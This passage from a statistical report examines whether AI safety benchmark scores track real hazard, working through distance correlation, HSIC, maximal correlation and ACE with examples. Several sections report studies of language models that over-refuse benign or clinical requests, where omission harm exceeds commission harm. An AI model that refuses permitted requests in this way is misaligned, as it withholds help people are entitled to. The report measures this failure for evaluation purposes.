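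If higher scores never made any level of harm more likely, each level would contribute a negative amount or nothing to the covariance. The covariance could then be zero only if every contribution were zero, which would make score and hazard independent. So when the population correlation is exactly zero but score and hazard are dependent, a higher score must make some level of harm more likely somewhere in the range. Dependence of this kind is therefore a warning about a safety benchmark, not evidence that it works.

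Rank correlation gives the opposite impression in this example. A randomly chosen high scorer causes less harm than a randomly chosen low scorer 99% of the time, so Spearman's coefficient is −0.98, with tied values sharing their average rank. The coefficient correctly indicates which model will usually do less harm, but it would mislead an insurer, who also has to pay for the other 1% of cases.

The correlation is zero in the population, but an auditor with a small sample would probably see a perfect negative correlation. With ten models from each group, the chance that no high scorer causes a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In that case, all ten low scorers have a harm of 1 and all ten high scorers have a harm of 0, so Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are both −1 and distance correlation is 1. Only 2 of the 184,756 ways of dividing the harms between the groups give a result this extreme,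 so a permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

If exactly one disaster occurs, which happens in about 9% of samples, Pearson's coefficient rises to +0.21, while Spearman's is still −0.78. Typical samples do not resemble the population. If the rare harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, high scorers would cause ten times as much harm on average as low scorers, but the same 90% of samples would still show a perfect association between higher scores and less harm.

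Heteroscedastic links are familiar from finance. Tjøstheim and colleagues describe GARCH models, in which each day's return is uncorrelated with the previous day's, but large movements tend to follow large movements. In a series they simulated from such a model, the correlation between consecutive values was only 0.018. A standard remedy is to correlate the squared returns, since these reflect volatility.

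That remedy suits a financial series with many large movements. It doesn't help with the 90% of samples above that contain no disaster, because every harm value in those samples is exactly 0.5 from the sample average, so the squared deviations are all equal. Even in the whole population, the correlation between belonging to the high-scoring group and the squared deviation of harm is only 0.07, because 99% of high scorers cause no disaster.

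### Too little refusal and too much

Average hazard can fall and then rise as a safety measure gets stricter, if the measure also causes harm. A model that refuses more requests helps fewer people do harm, but if it refuses too many, it also withholds help that people need. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, counts harm from inaction as well as action, and includes a "do nothing" option to measure the harm of inaction.

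*IatroBench* (2026) measured commission harm and omission harm for six models in clinical scenarios. Four of the six had an average commission harm below 0.5 on the benchmark's scale, but average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had less commission harm than Anthropic's Opus (0.09 against 0.16) but more omission harm (1.13 against 0.79), though an Opus model did the grading, which may have affected that comparison. The two kinds of harm don't always trade off, since Llama 4 Maverick had the most omission harm and nearly the most commission harm, at 0.60.

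*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a U-shape, from an experiment that adjusted refusal directly. The researchers steered a model to refuse more by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. Without steering, the model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones, because the researchers had balanced the test set that way. Both refusal rates rose with steering strength. The gap between them was largest at intermediate strengths and closed as the steering became stronger.

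Suppose that wrongly answering a harmful prompt and wrongly refusing a benign one are equally bad, so that their rates can be added together. The total is 1 when the model's activations are left unchanged, falls below 1 at intermediate strengths of change, and returns towards 1 as the model comes to refuse everything. The link between refusal and total failures is therefore U-shaped, although this result comes from changing a model's activations, not from comparing released models.

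The harms from answering too much and refusing too much must be closely balanced for the correlation to vanish, as a constructed example shows. Let x be how strict a model is, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let its total harm be (1 − x)² from answering too much plus x² from refusing too much. Total harm is lowest at x = 0.5 and symmetric around it, so Pearson's coefficient is zero. If harm from refusal counts for half as much, the lowest point moves to x = 2/3 and the coefficient becomes −0.79. An auditor would then report that stricter models are safer, even though harm rises with strictness among the strictest third.

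The correlation depends as much on which models are tested as on the weights. In the symmetric version, an auditor who tested only models with x above 0.5 would find a correlation of +0.97 between strictness and harm, while one who tested only the others would find −0.97. Both results are accurate for the models tested, but each describes only one side of the U-shaped relationship.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared how often 21 openly available models refused benign prompts with how often those models gave unsafe responses to toxic ones. The correlation was −0.032 (p = 0.89), and they concluded that a model's refusal rate provides "essentially no information" about how vulnerable it is to adversarial prompts. Their results for five representative models on the OR-Bench test suggest another possibility.

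| Model | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Among these five models, the two with high rates of unsafe responses were the ones that refused least and most. Pearson's coefficient for the five is −0.04 and Spearman's is −0.10, so neither reflects that pattern. But the pattern depends on one model at each end, and the other 16 models might not fit it. A linear relation also remains possible, because the usual 95% interval for a correlation of −0.032 among 21 models runs from −0.46 to 0.41. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two automated judges often disagreed about which responses were unsafe, though they agreed well on refusals of benign prompts.

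The U-shape here, if it exists, differs from the one in the constructed example because refusing benign prompts did not cause Airavata's unsafe responses. The model seems to have struggled to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models like this react to surface signals of risk instead of the user's intent. A developer can learn more about what to fix from the two error rates, which they report separately, than from a significant result in a nonlinear test on a single refusal score.

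### Trends that cancel between groups

Pooling different kinds of models can also produce a zero correlation. In a hypothetical example, hazard falls by one unit per point of score in one group of models and rises by one unit per point in another, perhaps because higher-scoring models in the second group are also more capable. If the groups are equally large and have the same distribution of scores and the same average hazard, the pooled data have the same average hazard at every score, so Pearson's coefficient is zero.

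The trends don't have to be opposite. In the following constructed example, a higher score goes with less harm at both developers.

| Developer | Benchmark score | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 |
| A | 70 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 30 |

For each developer, a model that scores 20 points higher has 20 fewer units of hazard. Yet across all four models, Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are both zero. Developer B's models score higher on average but also cause more harm, perhaps because more people use them for risky work. The law of total covariance splits the pooled covariance into the average covariance within each developer's models, here −100, and the covariance between the developers' averages, here +100, which sum to zero.

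In the pooled data, average hazard is 30 at every score. A flat average like this rules out ordinary tracking only across the whole population, so a benchmark may still track hazard within each developer's models. With enough models in the same pattern, a nonlinear test would detect that score and hazard are dependent, but computing Pearson's coefficient separately for each developer would show why.

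Group differences can even reverse a correlation, as in the 1930 census data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity between a model's representations of two African languages predicts how well it transfers name recognition from one to the other. The Spearman correlation was −0.18 across all 396 combinations of model and language pair, but +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within the three individual models. The sign reversed because AfriBERTa had the highest average similarity of the three models but the lowest average accuracy.

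A grouping variable can hide a relation even when it explains little of the variation. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, language explained only 4% of the variance in one statistic, yet that statistic's correlation emerged after controlling for language.

Separate coefficients become impractical with many groups or when the third variable is continuous, as general capability is. The usual alternative is to add capability to a linear regression of hazard on score. Kunievsky shows that the coefficient on the score is then a weighted average of the local slopes only if the average score changes linearly with capability. If that relation is curved, the coefficient shrinks and can also be biased. Scores that rise with capability and then level off near the benchmark's maximum would violate the linearity condition.

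Lee and Zhang offer a test that doesn't assume a linear relationship. Its null hypothesis is that the score doesn't help predict average hazard once capability is known. The test first fits a flexible curve for average hazard given capability and subtracts it from each model's hazard to get residuals. It then uses the MDD to check whether the average residual varies with score and capability together. The p-value comes from a wild bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by multiplying the residuals by random numbers. However, the theory behind the test assumes that the residuals are independent of both score and capability. This excludes heteroscedastic links, so the test has no guaranteed false-alarm rate when high scorers have rare disasters.

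## How do distance correlation and HSIC work?

Lee and Zhang's test checks only for changes in average hazard. Distance correlation and HSIC test the broader hypothesis that score and hazard are independent, so with enough data they can also detect a change in the spread of hazard or in the frequency of rare disasters. Distance correlation comes from statistics and HSIC from machine learning, but with matching settings they are the same test.

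### Distance covariance

Distance covariance measures how far the joint distribution of score and hazard is from the one they would have if they were independent and each kept its own distribution.

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, measure this gap with characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by averaging waves over it. At frequency t, the characteristic function of the score X is f_X(t) = E[e^(itX)], which combines the average of cos(tX) with the average of sin(tX). The joint characteristic function of score and hazard is f_XY(t, s) = E[e^(i(tX + sY))]. These averages determine the distributions completely, and X and Y are independent exactly when f_XY(t, s) = f_X(t)·f_Y(s) at every pair of frequencies. The squared distance covariance adds up the squared differences between the two sides:

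V²(X, Y) = (1/π²) ∬ |f_XY(t, s) − f_X(t)·f_Y(s)|² / (t²s²) dt ds

The difference inside the bars is the covariance between a wave in the score and a wave in the hazard. Pearson's coefficient uses only the covariance between X and Y themselves, which is zero when Y = X² and X is distributed symmetrically around zero. But cos(tX) has the same value at X and −X, so it can be correlated with X² even when X isn't.

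The formula also shows why a distance covariance of zero means independence. The squared difference is never negative and every frequency has a positive weight, so the integral is zero only if the difference is zero everywhere.

The weight 1/(t²s²) keeps the normalised measure from depending on the units of measurement. Many simpler weights fail. Székely and colleagues show that if the total weight were finite, the normalised measure would approach the square of Pearson's coefficient as the units got larger, so quantities that are dependent but uncorrelated could get a value arbitrarily close to zero.

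The definition requires score and hazard to have finite averages. Benchmark scores and harm rates meet this requirement because they are bounded. The severity of harm, measured in deaths or dollars, could have such a heavy tail that its average is infinite. In that case, an analyst can transform severity to a bounded scale or use a version of the measure that raises distances to a power below 1.

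### The calculation

Nobody has to compute the integral, because it equals an expression that uses only distances between pairs of models:

V² = Cov(|X − X′|, |Y − Y′|) − 2·Cov(|X − X′|, |Y − Y″|)

Here (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) are two more models, chosen independently. For a sample of n models, the calculation has five steps:

1. Find the distance between every pair of scores, a_kl = |x_k − x_l|, and between every pair of hazards, b_kl = |y_k − y_l|.
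2. Double-centre both tables of distances. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. Call the results A_kl and B_kl.
3. Multiply matching entries and average all n² products. This gives the squared distance covariance, V²(X, Y).
4. Do the same with A and itself, and with B and itself, to get the distance variances V²(X) and V²(Y). The distance correlation is the square root of V²(X, Y) / √(V²(X)·V²(Y)).
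5. Get a p-value from a permutation test, as for Pearson's coefficient.

For two different models, a positive A_kl means that their scores are further apart than expected from their average distances to all the models. The distance covariance is large when the pairs that are further apart than expected in score are also further apart than expected in hazard.

The distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, and in a sample it equals 1 only if the points lie exactly on a sloping line. If score and hazard are jointly normal, the distance correlation is between 89% and 100% of the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a distance correlation of 0.45. An auditor would therefore learn much the same thing about an ordinary linear trend from either coefficient.

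The permutation test controls false alarms even when the data are very heavy-tailed. Székely and colleagues simulated 25 cases of independent data from a distribution with no finite mean and tested for dependence at the 10% level. Distance covariance raised a false alarm 10.1% of the time, compared with 31.5% for a classical test that assumes normal data. The moment condition matters for detecting real dependence, but the permutation test doesn't need it to avoid false alarms.

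For the five models in the first table of this report, the distance correlation is 0.83, but 28 of the 120 possible arrangements of the hazards give a value at least as large, so the p-value is 0.23. Pearson's coefficient gave a lower p-value of 0.15 for the same data because hazard falls roughly along a line in that table, which is the kind of relationship it is designed to detect.

### Five points on a parabola

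Distance correlation should have the advantage when Pearson's coefficient is zero, as it is for X = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and Y = X² = (4, 1, 0, 1, 4). These are the scores and hump-shaped hazards (4, 22, 28, 22 and 4) from the first section, rescaled as X = (score − 80)/5 and Y = (28 − hazard)/6. Changing units or reversing a scale does not affect distance correlation, so the results below apply to that example too.

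The points at X = −2 and X = 2 are 4 apart in X. Each is 2 from the five points on average, counting its distance of zero from itself, and the average of the whole table is 1.6. The centred distance is therefore 4 − 2 − 2 + 1.6 = 1.6. The full table for X is:

| X | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
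| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The same calculation for Y, with rows and columns still labelled by X, gives:

| X | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |
| −1 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 1.76 | −0.64 | −2.24 | −0.64 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.36 | −1.04 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.36 |
| 2 | −2.24 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.24 |

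The 25 products of matching entries add up to 11.2, so the squared distance covariance is 11.2/25 = 0.448. The distance variances are 1.216 for X and 2.330 for Y. The squared distance correlation is 0.448/√(1.216 × 2.330), or 0.27, and its square root is 0.52.

The distance correlation of 0.52 is no evidence of a link that Pearson's coefficient missed, though an auditor might read it as moderate evidence. The five Y values have 30 distinct arrangements, and 23 of them give a distance covariance at least as large as the parabola's, so the p-value is 23/30, or 0.77. The parabola's squared distance covariance is also below 0.704, the average over all the arrangements.

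The diagonals of the two tables explain how the coefficient can be so high. Diagonal entries compare each point with itself, at a distance of zero, so after centring they are never positive, and the product of two such entries is never negative. Here, the five diagonal products add up to 15.04 and the 20 products that compare different points add up to −3.84, so the total is positive only because of the diagonal.

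### Bias correction

The diagonal makes the ordinary distance covariance too large on average, especially in small samples. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, correct this by setting the diagonal to zero and adjusting the centring of the other entries. (They developed the correction to define partial distance correlation, which adjusts for a third variable and comes up again in a later section.) For two different models k and l, the corrected entry is

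Ã_kl = a_kl − a_k·/(n − 2) − a_·l/(n − 2) + a_··/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where a_k· and a_·l are the totals of row k and column l, and a_·· is the total of the whole table. After the same correction to the hazard distances, the sum of the products divided by n(n − 3) is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance covariance. It requires at least four models.

For the five-point parabola, this estimate is −0.8. The corrected distance variances are 1.067 and 3.6, so the corrected coefficient is −0.8/√(1.067 × 3.6), or about −0.41. No other arrangement of the same Y values gives a lower result, so a permutation test based on the corrected statistic has a p-value of 1.

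The minus sign comes from estimation error and doesn't mean that Y falls as X rises. The corrected coefficient estimates the squared distance correlation, which can't be negative in the population. When X and Y are independent, the true value is zero, so an unbiased estimate must sometimes be negative for its errors to average out. For the five models in the first table of this report, the corrected coefficient is 0.37 and the uncorrected squared coefficient is 0.68.

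Having 50 models, ten at each of the five points, would solve the problem in this example. The uncorrected distance correlation would still be 0.52, but the average squared distance covariance over all shuffles would fall from 0.704 to 0.057, about an eighth of the observed 0.448. The correction would change the squared coefficient only from 0.27 to 0.24. A distance correlation of 0.52 is therefore strong evidence of dependence with 50 models, though it is no evidence of it with five. Readers of an audit can learn very little from a distance correlation reported without the number of models and a p-value. Real data would not lie exactly on a curve, and a later section considers how many models a test then needs.

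### HSIC

HSIC uses similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel, k(x, x′), measures how similar two scores are, and a second kernel, l(y, y′), does the same for hazards. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/(2γ²)), which equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

Every valid kernel corresponds to a list of features, which are quantities computed from a score. The similarity of two scores is the sum of the products of their matching features. For example, the kernel xx′ + x²x′² has two features, x and x². A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, but nobody has to write them out because the kernel gives the similarities directly.

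The cross-covariance operator is a table of the covariances between every feature of the score and every feature of the hazard, with infinitely many rows and columns if necessary. HSIC is the sum of the squares of these covariances, also called the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the operator.

In the parabola example, HSIC detects a relation that Pearson's coefficient misses. We treat the five points as the whole population and use the features x and x² for X and the feature y for Y. The covariance between X and Y is zero, but the covariance between X² and Y is 2.8, so HSIC is 0² + 2.8² = 7.84.

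For a sample of n models, put the similarities between scores in an n × n matrix K and those between hazards in a matrix L. Then

HSIC = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. Multiplying by H on both sides double-centres a matrix, so the formula multiplies matching centred entries and adds them up, just as distance covariance does. Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels*, divide by n² instead of (n − 1)². This makes no difference to a permutation test, because it rescales the real and shuffled values equally.

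HSIC gives some features more weight than others. Wang, Yan and Du (2023), in *Interpretation and visualization of distance covariance through additive decomposition of correlations formula*, rewrite it as a weighted sum of squared correlations between standardised features. In the simple cases they studied, features with more complicated shapes had smaller weights. If hazard rose and fell several times as the score increased, the link would appear mainly in these features, so detecting it would take more data than detecting a single hump. They also point out that a significant result doesn't show how the variables are related, and suggest plotting the pairs of features that contribute most. For a benchmark, such a plot could show whether a significant result comes from a steady trend or a hump.

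### Choosing a kernel

A short list of features can miss a relation. In the earlier example of rare disasters among high scorers, average harm was the same in both groups, so if the analyst's only feature of harm is its amount, that feature has zero covariance with any feature of the score.

A kernel is "characteristic" if any two different distributions have different average features. If the kernels for score and hazard are both characteristic, HSIC is zero only if score and hazard are independent. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at any bandwidth, but in practice the bandwidth strongly affects which relations a test can detect.

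If the bandwidth for the score is tiny, each model is similar only to itself and K is almost the identity matrix. Every shuffle then gives nearly the same value of HSIC, so the test can't detect anything. If the bandwidths for both score and hazard are huge, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − (x − x′)²/(2γ²). Double-centring this leaves (x − x̄)(x′ − x̄)/γ², where x̄ is the average score. HSIC is then proportional to the squared ordinary covariance, so it misses the parabola just as Pearson's coefficient does.

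The usual compromise is to set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of cases. For the five-point parabola, the median is 2 for X and 3 for Y. The resulting HSIC test gives a p-value of 17/30, or 0.57, so it provides no evidence of dependence either.

No kernel is best for every kind of dependence. Sejdinovic and colleagues ran tests on 1,024 simulated cases in which two sets of variables were dependent but uncorrelated. The Gaussian kernel detected the dependence more often than ordinary distance covariance did. Distances raised to the power 1/6 did better than the Gaussian kernel, especially when the dependence was weak. When the dependence was wave-like instead, ordinary distance covariance outperformed the Gaussian kernel.

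An auditor who tries several kernels and reports the smallest p-value will raise too many false alarms. The simplest remedy is to choose the kernel before looking at the hazard data. Alternatively, the auditor can repeat the kernel search within every shuffle, so that the real result is compared with shuffled results selected in the same way.

### Why agreement between them adds little

Distance covariance is a special case of HSIC. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove this using kernels built from distances. ("RKHS" stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of features that belongs to a kernel.) With a suitable scaling, the distance kernel is

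k(x, x′) = ½(|x − z| + |x′ − z| − |x − x′|)

where z is any fixed point. The terms |x − z| and |x′ − z| each depend on only one of the two models, so double-centring removes them. What remains is the centred distance multiplied by −½. The hazard kernel contributes another factor of −½, so HSIC with these kernels is exactly a quarter of the squared distance covariance, if both calculations average over n² products.

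A kernel can also be converted to a kind of distance, k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). *The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods in Hypothesis Testing* (Shen and Vogelstein, 2019) gives a simpler conversion from distance to similarity, in which the similarity of two cases is the largest distance in the sample minus the distance between them. It proves that the two methods then give the same sample statistic and p-value. In a check on 100 points from the curve y = x², HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and distance covariance with the matching distance both came to 0.1169.

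If an auditor runs both tests with matching choices of distance and kernel, a significant result from the second test only repeats the first. Software normally uses ordinary distances for distance covariance and a Gaussian kernel for HSIC, and Shen and Vogelstein note that the p-values then differ. They were 0.77 and 0.57 for the parabola. Even so, both tests use the same models and hazard measurements, so an unusual sample or a biased grader is likely to affect both. Evidence from new models, or from a separate way of measuring hazard, would be a much better check.

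One practical advantage of the kernel version is that it applies to text and graphs as well as numbers, as Sejdinovic and colleagues note. In principle, an auditor could test whether the text of a model's benchmark responses is related to its hazard, without first reducing the responses to a score.

### Direction and scale

Neither measure distinguishes a positive relationship from a negative one. If the auditor reversed the hazard column in the first table of this report, so that the models with the highest scores caused the most harm, the distance correlation would still be 0.83. A benchmark that reliably ranked models in the wrong order could therefore pass a dependence test with a very small p-value. At a minimum, the auditor also needs a rank correlation and a plot of the data.

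Distance correlation is the same whether the auditor counts harmful responses per thousand conversations or per million. It can change if the auditor takes logarithms or, as Székely and Rizzo note, replaces the values with ranks. Suppose five models have evenly spaced scores and cause 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 units of harm. The distance correlation between score and harm is 0.79 for the raw harms and 1 for their logarithms, which are a linear function of the scores.

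The p-value can change too. Replacing the Y values of the five-point parabola with their square roots keeps them in the same order but raises the p-value of the uncorrected test from 23/30 to 27/30.

Taking logarithms can't create or remove dependence, so tests on raw and logged harm have the same null hypothesis, but they are sensitive to different departures from it. On the raw scale, the few most harmful models account for most of the distances, which may be what an insurer wants. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between 1 and 10 units of harm counts as much as the gap between 1,000 and 10,000. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts often add a small constant first when some models have no recorded harm, but the size of the constant affects the distances.

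HSIC with a Gaussian kernel also depends on whether harm is raw or log-transformed. If the bandwidth is a fixed number, even a change of units affects the result. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance prevents the change of units from mattering, because the bandwidth then scales with the data.

### Testing many subscores together

Many benchmarks report separate scores for topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and an auditor may also have several measures of hazard. Both methods can test all the subscores against all the hazard measures at once. The analyst treats each model's subscores as the coordinates of a point, measures the straight-line distances between points, and does the same for the hazard measures.

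Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) found in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* that distance covariance and HSIC with the usual kernels detect essentially only linear dependence when both lists of measurements are long compared with the number of cases.

The reason is that distances between points with many coordinates are all nearly equal. With 100 independent, normally distributed subscores of equal variance, the squared distance between two models typically differs from its average by only about 14%. Over such a narrow range, the distance is almost a linear function of the squared distance. Double-centring the squared distances leaves −2 times the sum, over all subscores, of the product of the two models' deviations from the average. The squared distance covariance is then approximately

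(1/τ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Yⱼ)²

where Xᵢ is a subscore, Yⱼ is a measure of harm, and τ is a scaling constant. This is a sum of squared ordinary covariances. If every harm had a hump-shaped relation to some subscore and no pair were correlated, the sum would be zero. Zhu and colleagues show that a standardised version of the test would then detect the dependence no more often than it raises false alarms.

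The theorem requires many subscores and many measures of harm, but auditors will often have only one measure of harm. Applying the same approximation to the subscores alone gives a sum of squared martingale difference divergences, the measure that Lee and Zhang use, but with the roles reversed. The test then responds if the average of some subscore changes with hazard. It would still largely miss a symmetric hump, because models with the same hazard would be equally likely to have low or high subscores, so the average subscore would be the same at every level of hazard.

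The theorem also assumes that the subscores are not too strongly related. Capability benchmarks would probably violate this assumption, since Ren and colleagues found that a single component accounted for most of the variance in their scores. If one factor drives most of the subscores, some pairs of models will be much further apart than others, however many subscores there are. Safety benchmarks often correlate only weakly, so the theorem is more likely to apply to tests that combine their scores.

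Zhu and colleagues suggest computing the distance covariance for each pair of subscore and harm, summing the results, and applying one permutation test to the total. In their simulations, this detected nonlinear dependence better than treating each list of subscores or harms as a single point. The summed test isn't designed to detect relations that appear only when subscores are combined, such as a harm that requires both knowledge of weapons and willingness to help. An auditor who suspects such a relation can define the combination in advance and test it as a single score.

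## What do maximal correlation and Chatterjee's coefficient add?

A significant distance correlation or HSIC shows that score and hazard are related but not what the relation looks like. Estimating maximal correlation also produces two fitted curves that an auditor can plot. Chatterjee's coefficient, ξ (xi), estimates how nearly the score determines the hazard.

### The best pair of transformations

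HSIC adds up squared covariances between many features of the score and many features of the hazard. Maximal correlation is the Pearson correlation of the single best pair:

S(X, Y) = sup corr(f(X), g(Y))

Here "sup" means the highest value that the correlation reaches or approaches, over all functions f and g for which f(X) and g(Y) have finite, positive variance. Hirschfeld and Gebelein introduced the idea in 1935 and 1941. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, listed seven properties that a measure of dependence should have, and showed that maximal correlation has them all:

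1. It exists for any two quantities that vary.
2. It is the same for X and Y as for Y and X.
3. It lies between 0 and 1.
4. It is 0 only if X and Y are independent, and always then.
5. It is 1 if either quantity is a function of the other.
6. It stays the same if a one-to-one function relabels the values of X or Y.
7. It equals the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient if X and Y are jointly normal.

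To prove the fourth property, let f be 1 for scores below a and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 for hazards below b and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is P(X < a and Y < b) − P(X < a)·P(Y < b). If the maximal correlation is zero, this difference is zero for every a and b, which makes X and Y independent.

Rényi gives Y = 5X³ − 3X, with X uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, as an example of a relationship that Pearson's coefficient misses. Y rises, falls and rises again as X increases, and Pearson's coefficient is exactly zero. Applying f(x) = 5x³ − 3x to X and leaving Y unchanged gives a correlation of 1.

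### A value of 1 is easy to reach

In the earlier example of rare disasters among high scorers, Pearson's coefficient was zero, but the maximal correlation is 1. Let f be 1 for low scorers and 0 for high scorers, and let g be 1 when harm is 1 unit and 0 when it is 0 or 100. Every low scorer causes 1 unit of harm and no high scorer does, so f and g always agree.

That g gives a disaster the same value as no harm. The perfect correlation therefore doesn't measure the risk of disasters, and it would still be 1 if each disaster caused a million units of harm. It also doesn't mean that the score determines the harm, since nobody could tell from the score which high scorers will cause disasters. Rényi noted that maximal correlation can equal 1 when neither quantity is a function of the other.

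Domanovitz and Erez (2019), in *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis*, complain that the coefficient "equals one too easily". In their example, two whole numbers are always both odd or both even but are otherwise unrelated. Their maximal correlation is 1, although they become almost independent as their range grows. *Four simple axioms of dependence measures* proves that this kind of behaviour is unavoidable under Rényi's sixth property, which requires a measure to stay the same under every one-to-one relabelling. Such a measure cannot be continuous, so a tiny change in the data's distribution can change it drastically. Distance correlation lacks the sixth property and satisfies all four of that paper's axioms.

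Clusters are a more realistic problem for an audit. Buja and Kass, in *Some Observations on ACE Methodology*, point out that when data fall into two groups in opposite corners of the plot, the maximal correlation is 1 whatever the relationship within each group. A panel would have this pattern if its old models had low scores and high hazard and its new models had high scores and low hazard. The benchmark could then have a maximal correlation of 1 with hazard and still be useless for choosing between two new models.

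One remedy is to require g to be increasing, so that greater harm never gets a lower value. In the rare-disaster example, this lowers the coefficient only to 0.99, because g can still assign the same value to 1 unit and 100 units. Domanovitz and Erez therefore also limit the slope of g to between κ and 1/κ, where the analyst chooses κ between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 0.96 with κ = 0.1, 0.20 with κ = 0.5, and zero with κ = 1, which leaves harm on its original scale. The result depends almost entirely on how much the analyst lets g shrink the gap between 1 and 100 units, which is a judgement about severity, not a statistical question.

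### Alternating conditional expectations

The search for f and g covers infinitely many functions, so *The Randomized Dependence Coefficient* (2013) calls maximal correlation an abstract concept and not a practical measure. The classic way to approximate it is the alternating conditional expectations algorithm (ACE), which Breiman and Friedman (1982) describe in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*. For one score and one hazard, it works as follows:

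1. Start with g(Y) equal to the hazard itself, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Set f(x) to the average of g(Y) among models with score x.
3. Set g(y) to the average of f(X) among models with hazard y, and rescale it to variance 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

An average is the best prediction under squared error, so no step makes the fit worse. Breiman and Friedman prove that the procedure converges to an optimal pair of functions, but only if the starting guess is correlated with the optimal g.

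The rare-disaster example violates that condition. Average harm is 1 in both groups, so step 2 makes f constant and the algorithm stops with a correlation of zero. If the analyst starts instead from whether a model caused any harm, the algorithm reaches a correlation of 1 in a single round. Step 2 gives averages of 1 for low scorers and 0.01 for high scorers, and step 3 then assigns 1 to a harm of 1 unit and 0.01 to harms of 0 and 100 (before rescaling). An auditor who uses ACE to look for links that Pearson's coefficient misses should try more than one starting point.

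### Why unrestricted functions fail on a sample

If every model in a sample has a different score, the average hazard at each score is the hazard of a single model. The f from step 2 then reproduces every hazard exactly, and the correlation is 1. The correlation is also 1 after every shuffle of the hazard column, so a permutation test has a p-value of 1.

For the five models in the first table of this report, f only has to satisfy f(70) = 30, f(75) = 34, f(80) = 14, f(85) = 24 and f(90) = 8. Joining these points with straight lines gives such a function. We can test how well it predicts by leaving out models B, C and D in turn and reading each one's hazard off the line between its neighbours.

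| Model left out | Actual hazard | Predicted by joining the neighbours | Predicted by a straight line through the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 34 | 22 | 24.6 |
| C | 14 | 29 | 24.0 |
| D | 24 | 11 | 13.4 |

The curve that fitted perfectly is off by 13.3 on average, and the straight line by 10.0. The correlation between the curve's predictions and the actual hazards falls from 1 to −0.39. Three predictions are weak evidence about the benchmark, but they show that the original correlation of 1 was no evidence that the curve could predict hazards.

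Any usable estimate must therefore restrict f and g. Breiman and Friedman replace the exact averages with a smoother, which fits short straight lines to models with similar scores. They simulated 100 datasets of 200 points each, with a true maximal correlation of 0.8165, and ACE's estimates averaged 0.808. They also compared each estimate with one computed from the known best functions. With 100 points per dataset instead of 200, the average gap between the two was about the same, but the gaps varied nearly twice as much across datasets. Panels of AI models are usually much smaller than these datasets, so an auditor can take little reassurance from this result.

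*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) restricts f and g to polynomials whose degrees the analyst chooses. Even a low degree can overfit a small panel. A polynomial of degree d fitted to the scores of n models will explain, on average, d/(n − 1) of the variance in their hazards even if the scores and hazards are unrelated. For a cubic and 12 models, that is 27%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52, and transforming the hazard as well would raise both figures.

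Giuliani and Lombardi prove that their coefficient never falls as the degree rises, so selecting the degree with the largest coefficient would always lead to the highest one available. On three datasets of social statistics, they found that degrees above about 3 added little. An auditor can fix the degree in advance, or choose it by how well the fitted functions correlate on models left out of the fit. To get a p-value, the auditor has to repeat the whole fitting procedure after every shuffle.

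### What the fitted curves show

Maximal correlation is useful mainly because the analyst can plot f and g. Breiman and Friedman applied ACE to house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. An earlier analysis had assumed that the logarithm of price rises with the square of the number of rooms. The curve ACE fitted was roughly flat below six rooms and rose steeply above that.

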